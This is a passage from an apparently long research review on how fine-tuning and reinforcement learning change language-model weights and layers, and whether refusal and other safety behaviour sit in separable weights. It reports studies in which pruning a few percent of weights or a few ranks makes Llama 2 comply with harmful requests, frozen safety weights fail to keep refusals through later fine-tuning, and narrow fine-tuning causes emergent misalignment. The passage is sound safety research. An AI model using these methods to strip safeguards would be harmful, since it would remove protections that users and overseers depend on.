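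They also rotated the internal coordinates of selected layers without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance. This is good evidence that the location of the changes depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. Rounding may also contribute, because the rotation alters which weights are small enough for a tiny update to change their stored value.

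In another experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with half the weights in its main matrices frozen. After 320 steps, the average mathematics score was 53.8 when only the weights most closely tied to the principal directions could change, and 55.4 when only the others could. Training all of them gave 57.4. Reinforcement learning seems to favour weights away from the principal directions, but a gap of 1.6 points doesn't suggest that it depends on those weights.

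SFT may not need its larger disturbance of the principal directions either. Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took models that had finished SFT and removed the part of the weight difference that acts on the strongest input patterns:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W*<sub>0</sub> + Δ*W*(*I* − *P*)

*W*<sub>0</sub> is the matrix before SFT, *I* is the identity matrix, and *P* picks out the part of an input that lies along those patterns. The method involves no further training. For Qwen2.5-7B after mathematics SFT, it raised the average score by 2.85 points on mathematics and 2.26 points on other tasks. So at least some of SFT's changes to the principal directions were unhelpful even for the mathematics it was meant to teach.

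### When reinforcement learning follows SFT

Many developers run SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) studied 12 post-training chains and found that SFT accounted for nearly all of the total weight change. The norm of the reinforcement learning update was only 0.004 to 0.17 times that of the combined update.

They also compared the directions of the updates by taking the cosine of the angle between them, using the part of each update that recombines the pretrained singular directions. The reinforcement learning update was almost at right angles to the preceding SFT update (a cosine near 0).

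Two random vectors with millions of entries are almost exactly at right angles, so finding that the weight changes from SFT and reinforcement learning are too doesn't show that the second stage teaches something separate. The cosine between them has to be compared with chance. In six of the 12 cases it was slightly but significantly negative, meaning that reinforcement learning undid a little of the SFT. In three it was slightly positive, and in three it was indistinguishable from chance.

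The same caution applies to two other papers that report nearly perpendicular updates. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares reinforcement learning runs on different tasks, and *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) compares SFT on new documents with the reinforcement learning that follows.

Qi, Tang and Zhu found that singular values hardly changed under SFT either, with a cosine above 0.9999 between the values before and after every stage. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but at least part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers measured change. A cosine ignores any change that scales all the singular values equally, while the measure used by Zhu and colleagues counts it.

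A controlled comparison in the same paper poses a more serious challenge. Two runs started from the same base model, one using SFT and the other reinforcement learning, and their updates were nearly identical in direction and size. Qi, Tang and Zhu conclude that knowing the algorithm is not enough to predict the geometry of the update, and that the data and the amount of computation matter more.

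In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with different methods on a fixed set of mathematics solutions written by a larger model, using LoRA with the same initial values. The updates from SFT on all the solutions and SFT on only the correct ones had a cosine similarity of 0.977. Training on the same solutions with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against others at the same problem, gave an update whose cosine similarity with the SFT update was about 0.74.

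When GRPO trained on the model's own fresh attempts instead, the cosine similarity between its weight update and SFT's fell to 0.025. The norm of the GRPO update was 0.30, compared with 2.84 for SFT. Changing the source of the training text therefore moved the update further from SFT's than changing the objective did.

The DPO update was also nearly perpendicular to the SFT update and about 13 times smaller. But DPO training used a learning rate ten times lower and far fewer examples, so the DPO objective may not be the reason.

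SFT lowered the model's GSM8K score from 94.0% to 87.6%, while GRPO on fresh attempts left it at 93.7%, so the small update came from a run that barely changed the score. Nikolich and colleagues also repeated SFT with a different random seed, and the two updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Yet blending the two did not noticeably raise the model's error, which suggests that they had reached much the same solution despite the low similarity.

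### Learning from 13 trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how few numbers a model needs to learn in order to improve at mathematics. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix as follows:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v*<sub>*k*</sub>*P*<sub>*k*</sub>)*V*<sup>T</sup>

*U*, Σ and *V* hold the two largest singular components of *W*, and the *P* matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>*k*</sub>, which many matrices can share. Changing one of these numbers generally changes every entry of every matrix that uses it, so training thirteen values changes a vastly larger number of weights. Before rounding, the weight difference is dense and has a rank of at most two in each matrix.

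The main TinyLoRA experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved 76% of GSM8K problems before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. SFT reached 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts, and worked best with at least a million. TinyLoRA changes the weights only along their principal directions, so reinforcement learning can succeed in those directions even though it tends to avoid them when it can change all the weights.

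The 15-point gain probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. In a second set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised its score to 91.8%. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from matching the prompt or the answer format. The improvement was larger on harder material. Across GSM8K and five harder benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full training raised it to 55.2%.

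Larger models needed fewer trained numbers. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and the Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only mathematics, so their results don't show that 13 numbers would be enough to teach refusal or a persona.

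One proposed explanation for the gap between the methods is that they supply different amounts of information. With four attempts at a problem and a right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning provides at most four bits of useful information per problem in each pass through the data. A written solution contains many more bits, but most of them concern wording and other details that don't affect the answer. SFT trains the model to reproduce all of these details, and a very small update can't store that much information.

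Morris and colleagues ran SFT on solutions that the model had not written itself, and they acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. The results from Mukherjee and colleagues make this quite likely.

Changing just 13 numbers can alter so many answers partly because each number moves many weights together, so the effects of those changes can add up as they do in the constant matrix. The update also acts at every token, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. For example, if the update raises the chance that a sentence begins by checking earlier work from 5% to 12.5%, the chance of at least one check in a 20-sentence solution rises from 64% to 93%.

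This helps only if the model can already check its work properly. Morris and colleagues suggest that the weights already contain the necessary knowledge and that only the style has to change, for instance towards longer answers.

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) had proposed something similar after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA and reinforcement learning. Their best version solved 43.33% of the 2024 AIME problems, up from 23.33%. Five models that others had trained from the same starting point without LoRA scored between 26.67% and 43.33%. Both teams present the idea as a hypothesis. High scores from small updates fit this hypothesis, but they don't show whether style was the only thing that changed.

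### What this means for comparing safety with reasoning

It is fairly safe to predict that, in current practice, a typical SFT run on text from people or other models will nearly always produce a larger weight change, spread over more of the weights, than a typical RLVR run. The algorithms themselves may not cause this difference, because SFT usually also involves unfamiliar text and a higher learning rate. SFT on a model's own answers can leave more than 90% of the weights unchanged.

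*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares the methods on sycophancy alone, and it looks at activations instead of weights. Reinforcement learning kept the activations largely within the region that the base model already used. SFT moved them outside that region, and reinforcement learning after SFT did not bring them back. As in the weight studies, the first stage still influenced the result after the second.

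Suppose a developer teaches refusals by SFT on human-written responses and reasoning by RLVR. Judged by the norm or sparsity of the weight changes, safety would probably look like the deeper change, contrary to the common claim. If the developer instead taught refusals with DPO, after SFT had already made such responses familiar, safety would look shallow, even though the refusals could be word for word the same in both cases.

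A mixed SFT stage, such as Olmo 3 Think's, is no easier to interpret. Subtracting the weights before it from the weights after it gives the combined effect of the whole mixture, but doesn't show which examples caused which changes.

A fair comparison of refusal and reasoning training would use the same starting model, method, amount of data, optimizer and learning rate for both. The responses should be about equally likely under the starting model, which is hard to arrange because refusals are so predictable. The norm of each weight update should be computed from 32-bit weights so that rounding doesn't distort it. None of the studies above ran such a test for safety. Even if the two updates were equally large, refusal might still depend on far fewer weights than reasoning does, and only removing or restoring particular weights could reveal that.

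## Whether safety has weights of its own

A behaviour depends on more than the weights that training changed to produce it. To refuse a request for malware, a model has to parse the sentence and know what malware is, and it learned both in pretraining. Not every changed weight matters either, since Bao and colleagues' mathematics models improved after some of their weight changes were removed. Researchers therefore test which weights refusal depends on by removing weights from a safety-trained model or copying them into one without that training.

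Safety has weights of its own, in a useful sense, if someone could remove it with little damage to the model's other abilities. The main studies of this question seem to disagree, though they tested rather different things.

### How to test what a behaviour needs

A model has too many weights for anyone to remove them one at a time, so researchers estimate the effect of each removal. They collect examples of the behaviour and calculate how much a slight change in each weight would affect the model's error on them. Multiplying that sensitivity by the weight's value gives an importance score, which approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero.

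A weight with a high score may also affect many other behaviours. For example, weights that help produce grammatical English will score highly on refusals, because refusals are in English. Researchers therefore score all the weights again on ordinary instructions and answers, and exclude any that also rank high there from the high-scoring group. They then set the weights left in that group to zero and test the behaviour and a range of other abilities.

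The scores rate each weight separately, so they can miss weights that matter only in combination. If a model has two routes to a refusal and either one is enough, it will still refuse after losing one of them. The weights in both routes may therefore score near zero, even though removing both routes would end the refusals. The comparison set also protects only the abilities that its examples use.

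### Refusal in Llama 2

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied this approach to two chat versions of Llama 2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found that refusal depended on a small set of weights, under 3% of the total, that ordinary tasks mostly did not need. Without those weights, the model complied with nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Its average score on six tests of reading and common-sense reasoning stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 before.

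Guessing on those multiple-choice tests would average about 0.375, so a model that fell to 0.50 would have lost about two-fifths of its lead over guessing. But Wei and colleagues also removed ranks instead of individual weights, which could lower the scores less. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks, or fewer than 100 out of 4,096, made the model much less safe. In one case it complied with 71% of the harmful requests and still scored 0.58 on the tests.

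The results depended on the comparison set. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, regardless of what else those weights did, the average test score fell to about 0.35. Removing only the most important rank lowered it to 0.38. Both scores are close to chance, so the weights that matter most for refusal also matter for nearly everything else.

Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens. For more than half of them, a simple classifier reading the head's activations could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads ended refusals less selectively than removing the weights found by scoring, so a component can contain information about harm without being one that refusal specifically needs.

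If the model could refuse only by using the weights that Wei and colleagues had found, freezing those weights should preserve refusal during later training. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless instructions while freezing the weights most important for safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests it then complied with.

| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
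|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped noticeably when fine-tuning on ten examples but hardly at all with a hundred, even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism. This is plausible because training can still change the activations that reach a frozen weight by changing other weights.

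The weights found also depend on the harmful requests used to find them. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with ten datasets each. With the kind of score described above, the number of weights found by all ten searches divided by the number found by at least one was between 0.28 and 0.46. Excluding weights important for ordinary tasks lowered this ratio to between 0.15 and 0.26.

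Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. The searches still seem to share a core, because ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically none in common. The study measured overlap but didn't test whether removing that core alone would end refusals. Li and colleagues also cite two teams that preserved safety by freezing the regions they had identified, so freezing may not always fail as it did in Llama 2.

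### The main directions of the weight change

Some proposed defences are based on finding safety in directions instead of individual weights. The method is to take the difference between the weights of a base model and its post-trained version, which this literature calls the alignment update, and use singular value decomposition to find its strongest directions, which together span a subspace. If that subspace held the model's safety and little else, a developer could protect the model's safety by restricting how later fine-tuning acts on the subspace.

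In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the post-trained models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. Then they kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along the main alignment directions. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

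The main directions preserved more of both kinds of learning than random ones did. In Llama 2 7B, keeping half of the directions preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21–25% for random directions, and 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50%. The advantage was larger for harmful training in this example, but the sizes are hard to compare because mathematics was measured by accuracy and harmfulness by a language model's ratings. Ponkshe and colleagues see the main directions as ones in which any training strongly affects behaviour.

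They got a similar result when they tried to filter out harm. After training on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, they removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematics scores. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered mathematics scores less.

The main directions may have been the wrong place to look, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole updates. They reasoned that alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so the two should share a safety subspace if one exists. But harmful training overlapped more with mathematics training than with alignment training. This may be partly because those two runs started from the same model and used the same method. It is harder to explain another result that way. When the researchers fine-tuned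 base models only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped most with mathematics training. They got the same outcome when they repeated the tests on a small Llama model whose safety training used DPO.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples push a model's weights in almost the same few directions, so one general example can stand in for a whole batch. This low-rank result is compatible with that of Ponkshe and colleagues, which is about whether the directions are exclusive to safety. Safety training can use few directions even if mathematics training uses the same ones.

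### Producing harmful content

A model can also be safe because it cannot write a harmful answer, whether or not it refuses. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model needs to write such answers after an attack has bypassed its refusals. They studied the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, and again excluded weights that were important for following ordinary instructions.

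Pruning about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, which means setting them to zero, sharply reduced harmful generation. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.001% is about 80,000. In one of the hardest tests, the researchers suppressed refusals and supplied the start of a harmful answer. On a 0-to-1 scale that rates compliance and specific detail, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Under several other attacks, scores fell by more than 90%. When the pruned models could not refuse, they often produced repetitive or incoherent text.

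Two controls suggest that these particular weights matter. Pruning random weights of similar size in the same matrices had essentially no effect, and pruning the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful output less.

Pruning the weights found from one kind of harm reduced other kinds too. Pruning those found from malware requests, for example, reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets found from different kinds of harm overlapped substantially, but they had almost no overlap with the weights important for trivia questions.

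The pruned models could still recognise harm, though not perfectly. Orgad and colleagues had to supply a neutral or helpful opening to test this, because the models now refused even to discuss harmful requests. With such an opening, Llama's explanations of why a request was harmful scored 4.18 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before pruning. But the model also labelled 32% of benign requests as harmful, up from 2%. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful generation, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge.

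Scores on general benchmarks changed little, with the largest drop in instruction following, but they did not reflect some of the damage. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but now they often apologised first.

To check whether their method would make any ability look separable, Orgad and colleagues applied it to factual knowledge. Factual knowledge did not look separable, because pruning the weights behind trivia answers reduced harmful generation roughly in proportion to the loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that separability depends on the ability and not only on the method. It is weaker evidence about capability fine-tuning, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining. A better comparison for safety training would be an ability that post-training had improved, such as mathematics.

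### When harmful generation becomes separable

Pruning generally reduced harmful generation with less damage to other abilities in post-trained models than in their base models. To see when this difference arises, Orgad and colleagues pruned OLMo-3-7B at its public checkpoints, using the Instruct version for the stages after pretraining. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful generation that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 10 points. In both columns the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, and in the second they also suppressed refusals.

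| Checkpoint | Refusal left in place | Refusal suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | Not tested |
| After SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more. From the DPO stage onwards, pruning also made the model worse at writing harmful answers when it could no longer refuse. Orgad and colleagues describe this as alignment training compressing harmful generation into a smaller, more separable set of weights.

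The checkpoints show when the change occurred, but they can't show that DPO caused it, because the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective and came after all the earlier training. A version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training scored only 39.7% on the refusal-suppressed test, so instruction training alone is probably not enough to produce the change.

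### A different set for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain. When a user complains about her husband, for instance, a model trained on bad medical advice might suggest stealing from him. Other researchers have linked this behaviour to features of the model's persona, but Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights.

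Researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice, and used the resulting answers to find the relevant weights. Then they pruned those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on the same domain. The pruned model learned the narrow behaviour as well as an unpruned one did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers outside the domain. Pruning weights found from one domain usually worked for the others too.

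Pruning the weights for harmful generation had a smaller and less consistent effect on emergent misalignment. Harmful generation and emergent misalignment therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, even though both concern safety. One of the Qwen models also lost a good deal of coding ability when the researchers pruned the weights found using the extreme sports data.

These weights were in the model before the bad fine-tuning. The spread of the behaviour to new topics apparently depended on them, but a list of the weights that changed most during training might not show this.

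### Whether the results conflict

The label "safety weights" could fit either the weights identified by Wei and colleagues or those identified by Orgad and colleagues, though the two sets support almost opposite abilities. Removing the first set leaves a model that complies with harmful requests, while removing the second leaves one that struggles to comply even when it doesn't refuse.

Wei and colleagues' finding of separable ranks is in more tension with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding of no separable subspace, but the two groups chose directions differently. Wei and colleagues chose ranks by their effect on refusals and then subtracted whatever ordinary tasks needed, while Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest directions of the weight change without any such subtraction. When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction, removing a single rank ruined the model's general abilities, which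 fits the conclusion that the strongest directions serve many purposes.

The interventions also differ, since Wei and colleagues removed parts of a finished model and Ponkshe and colleagues filtered what a model learned in later training. Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment is closer to this filtering, and on these more similar tests the two teams broadly agree that protecting a supposed safety region does not reliably protect safety.

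A sparse set of weights also doesn't have to form a small subspace. A change to very few weights can have the highest possible rank, as with the diagonal matrix described earlier. The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned could be scattered across many directions and have a tiny norm, so they might not stand out in the strongest directions of an update.

The three results are therefore compatible, but some of their interpretations conflict. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning, while Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes at least harmful generation easier to separate. To narrow this disagreement, researchers could subtract the directions needed for ordinary tasks from the updates that Ponkshe and colleagues studied, then test whether what remains affects only safety. Ponkshe and colleagues also searched only linear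 subspaces, so their results can't rule out other kinds of structure.

The number of weights that a study finds depends partly on its method. Orgad and colleagues used two methods to remove refusal. One pruned about 2,600 times as many weights as the other, but their effects on refusal were similar. The difference between 3% and 0.001% therefore doesn't show that refusal is the deeper of the two behaviours.

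### Why a needed weight does not locate a mechanism

If removing a set of weights ends a behaviour, the behaviour depends on at least some of those weights. It may also depend on many weights outside the set, and those in the set may also serve other functions. Orgad and colleagues state that they showed the weights they identified to be necessary for generating harmful text, but not sufficient. A model that kept only those weights could not generate any text.

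*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* gives an example from a system that engineers fully understand, a processor that ran early video games. The researchers removed transistors one at a time from a simulation of the processor, and some removals stopped only one game. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that are not specific to any game. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor, even if Donkey Kong is the only game that fails without it.

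A weight that looks specific to refusal could similarly perform some general operation that matters more for refusals than for the comparison tasks. With a different comparison set, the same weight might no longer count as a safety weight. Pruned Llama's refusals of the finance questions show that pruning can impair performance on harmless tasks outside that set.

Setting outputs or weights to zero is also an artificial test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output, and that some researchers substitute an average output instead. The same concern applies to weights, since a model never trained with those weights at zero may fail for reasons that have little to do with their normal role. Returning weights to their values from before safety training would be a more natural way to find out what that training contributed.

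In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did the reverse. They copied weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training, to test whether those weights are enough to produce refusals when the rest of the model stays the same. They used two pairs of models and chose 30 requests from each of three benchmarks that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered.

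The experiment compared two parts of the layers, attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In the first pair, copying all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on the three benchmarks, while copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. The MLP weights contributed more, but copying them also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests.

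In the second pair, the complete safety-trained model refused all 30 requests on one benchmark. Copying in only its MLP weights produced 4 refusals and copying in only its attention weights produced none, so neither part was enough by itself for at least 26 of the requests. Zong and colleagues also found that copying in more MLP weights sometimes reduced the number of refusals. Whether a given weight helps a model refuse evidently depends on the values of the weights around it.

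## Which layers carry a behaviour

Researchers also divide a model by depth, and many papers claim to have found the layers responsible for a behaviour. Depending on the paper, these may be the layers that changed most in training, the layers that are enough to produce the behaviour when only they are trained, or the layers where steering brings it out most strongly, and these three sets often differ.

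### Where fine-tuning changes a model most

SFT usually changes the later layers most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models from twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, using mathematics, coding and general instruction data. The weights changed more in layers closer to the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where the norm of the change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the activations of the base and SFT models stayed very similar up to layer 56 of 64 and then diverged sharply.

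This pattern may have little to do with what the model is learning. Training measures the error at the output and passes a correction signal back through the layers, so the last layers may receive larger updates. Activations can also drift apart with depth because each layer works on the output of the layer before, including any changes to it.

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested the update-size explanation on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa fed each model the same 290 texts before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations at seven depths. At each depth, Billa rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance, so that a rotation alone would not count as a change. A straight line fitted to the seven distances has a positive slope if the change grows towards the output.

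The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs. Two of the five training set-ups used in those runs favour the later layers by design, because one gives them a higher learning rate and the other freezes the lower half of the model. But the slope was also positive when every layer had the same learning rate, and when every layer had a LoRA adapter.

### Making every layer take equal steps

Billa then repeated some of the runs with a control that makes every layer move by the same relative amount. Each training step works as follows:

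1. Save a copy of the weights.
2. Take an ordinary training step.
3. For each layer, measure the norm of the step and the norm of the saved weights.
4. Lengthen or shorten the layer's step until its norm is 0.1% of the norm of the saved weights, without changing its direction.

As a formula, with Δ*W* as the ordinary step:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W*<sub>old</sub> + 0.001 × (‖*W*<sub>old</sub>‖ / ‖Δ*W*‖) × Δ*W*

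Suppose an early layer and a late layer both have weights with a norm of 50, and an ordinary step would move the early layer by 0.01 and the late layer by 0.2. The control multiplies the early layer's step by five and divides the late layer's by four, so both move by 0.05. If the late-layer pattern were due only to larger updates, it should disappear.

It disappeared in some models but remained in others. The table gives the slopes for further training on each model's original task, predicting the next token or, for BERT, hidden words. In a sequential model, the attention output feeds into the MLP, while in a parallel model both receive the same input and the layer adds their outputs.

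| Model | Parameters | Layer design | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT | 125 million | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia | 160 million | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen | 350 million | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
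| Pythia | 1.4 billion | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Across all the training tasks, the pattern survived in 10 of 12 tests on the small sequential models but only 2 of 8 on the small parallel ones. Among the larger models, it survived more often in the parallel ones, so layer design alone does not explain the difference. Billa concludes that the pattern has several causes, whose importance depends on architecture, training task and model size.

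Even with this control, layers that take equal-sized steps can change by different total amounts, because one layer's steps may point the same way for thousands of updates while another's largely cancel out. The control can also amplify noise by scaling up very small updates in early layers, which Billa thinks happened in some of the tests where the pattern collapsed.

Billa applied the control only to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. All the runs used Wikipedia text, and none involved instruction tuning, safety training or persona training, so the study can't show where those kinds of training act. But further training on Wikipedia also concentrated changes in the last layers, so that pattern is weak evidence of anything specific to safety.

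### Reinforcement learning and safety data

Reinforcement learning may affect layers in a different pattern. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO changed the activations most around layer 12 of 28, while the early and late layers stayed fairly stable.

*When Gradient Importance Lies* (Sawant, 2026) used GRPO and LoRA to train the instruction-tuned version of that model on GSM8K, and measured each layer's gradient, which training uses to update the weights. The largest gradient was only 2.17 times the smallest. The top 30% of layers accounted for 35.7% of the total, whereas an earlier study of SFT had reported over 80%. The SFT figure comes from a different experiment, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

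Sawant then gave the layers with larger gradients a higher LoRA rank, keeping the total rank the same. Accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 74.5% when all the ranks were equal, though with 200 test problems and one run per setup, the difference could be due to chance. When Sawant assigned the ranks at random, the layers with higher ranks developed larger gradients, with a correlation of 0.97. The size of a layer's gradients therefore depends partly on how much capacity the trainer gave it, so it is a poor guide to which layers the task needs.

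*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare supervised fine-tuning on several datasets. These autoencoders are separate networks that split a model's activations into many features, each ideally with a single meaning. WildJailbreak, a safety dataset, changed 30 features at layer 7, three times as many as at layer 22. It was the only dataset that changed more features at the earlier layer. This suggests that the content of the training data can affect where changes appear, even when the training method stays the same. But the counts are small and cover only two layers, and they don't show how much each feature affects behaviour.

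A change can also look lower-rank at one layer than at another. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that, for mathematics, tool use and a language-inference task, a single direction accounted for 68–79% of the variance in the activation changes at layer 7, but only 17–33% at layer 22. Comparing the rank of the changes for two behaviours would be misleading if they were measured at different layers.

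Comparing harmful and harmless prompts can help separate safety-specific change from general change. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), which studies fine-tuning that damages safety, divides the change in a layer's activations on harmful requests by the change on ordinary instructions. A change that affects all prompts equally gives a ratio of 1. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio peaked in layers 20–26 and reached 2.27. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it peaked in layers 15–19, at 1.25 to 1.50. The ratio is a better measure of safety-specific change than the raw amount, though it can be high in a layer where both changes are small. The peaks differ too much between the two models to establish where safety damage occurs in general.

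### Which layers are enough to learn a behaviour

The layers that fine-tuning changes most may not be the ones that improve performance. In the models that Harada and colleagues trained, the weights changed most near the output, but the size of the change best predicted the gain in accuracy in layers about 60% of the way from input to output. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that changes in the middle layers caused the gains.

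Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly. They divided OLMo 2 models into five equal blocks of layers and placed LoRA adapters in some of them, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. On GSM8K, training only the second block of the 7-billion-parameter model gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for training every layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, training the middle three blocks gave 30%, all five gave 27%, and the first alone gave 22%. Training only the last block of the smallest model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all its layers.

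The most useful blocks differed between models, and the best of several results may stand out partly by chance. The general pattern is more convincing because it also appeared when Zhao and colleagues divided the 13-billion-parameter model into ten blocks and tested it on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first block to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. Training only the final layers therefore worked poorly, even though those layers changed most under ordinary SFT.

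Restoring layers to their original weights after training gives a different result. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restores four layers at a time in models fine-tuned on five datasets. With four of the datasets, restoring the first four layers hurt performance by far the most. In one case the score fell to 9.8, while restoring any other group left it at 55 or higher. With the fifth dataset, restoring the last four layers hurt performance the most.

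These results needn't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues. During full fine-tuning the layers adapt to one another, so restoring the original weights of the first few can give all the later layers inputs that no longer suit them. If those first layers had been frozen from the start, the later ones could have learned to work with them. A fully fine-tuned model may therefore depend on changes in some layers even though it could have learned the task without changing those layers.

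Freezing layers during training tests this more directly. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* reports that freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning removed much of the improvement, while freezing the early layers gave better results than training the whole model. The improvement in these visual reasoning models apparently depended on changes to the middle and late layers.

A layer can also become vital to a skill during pre-training, before any fine-tuning. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by setting its attention and MLP weights to zero. Mathematics accuracy fell by 60–80% when they disabled layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions trained with instruction tuning,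 on a stronger model's outputs, or with RLVR. Disabling a single layer usually did much less damage to accuracy on trivia questions, which fell by at most 10–30%.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes which layers mathematical reasoning depends on, and that post-training builds on those layers. Anyone who disabled layers only in the RLVR model might wrongly infer that reinforcement learning had made its mathematical reasoning depend on layer 23.

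*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that safety training can work well when it changes only a few layers. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B to respond safely using LoRA adapters in only five layers, spaced from layer 10 to layer 30. The adapters began with directions that a sparse autoencoder had linked to the difference between safe and unsafe responses. The resulting model responded safely up to 99.6% of the time, 7.4 percentage points more often than a fully fine-tuned one. The starting directions and the learning rate also differed between the two methods, so the choice of layers may not explain the advantage.

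Transplants by Zong and colleagues suggest that the middle layers are important for refusal. Starting from a model without safety training, they repeatedly copied in whichever four-layer block of MLP weights produced the most new refusals, and layers 8–11 were chosen first in all six searches. But that block alone may not be enough to produce the whole behaviour. When they instead copied in five complete layers from the middle, one model refused at most 11 of 30 harmful requests and the other refused none.

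### How far a trained persona spreads

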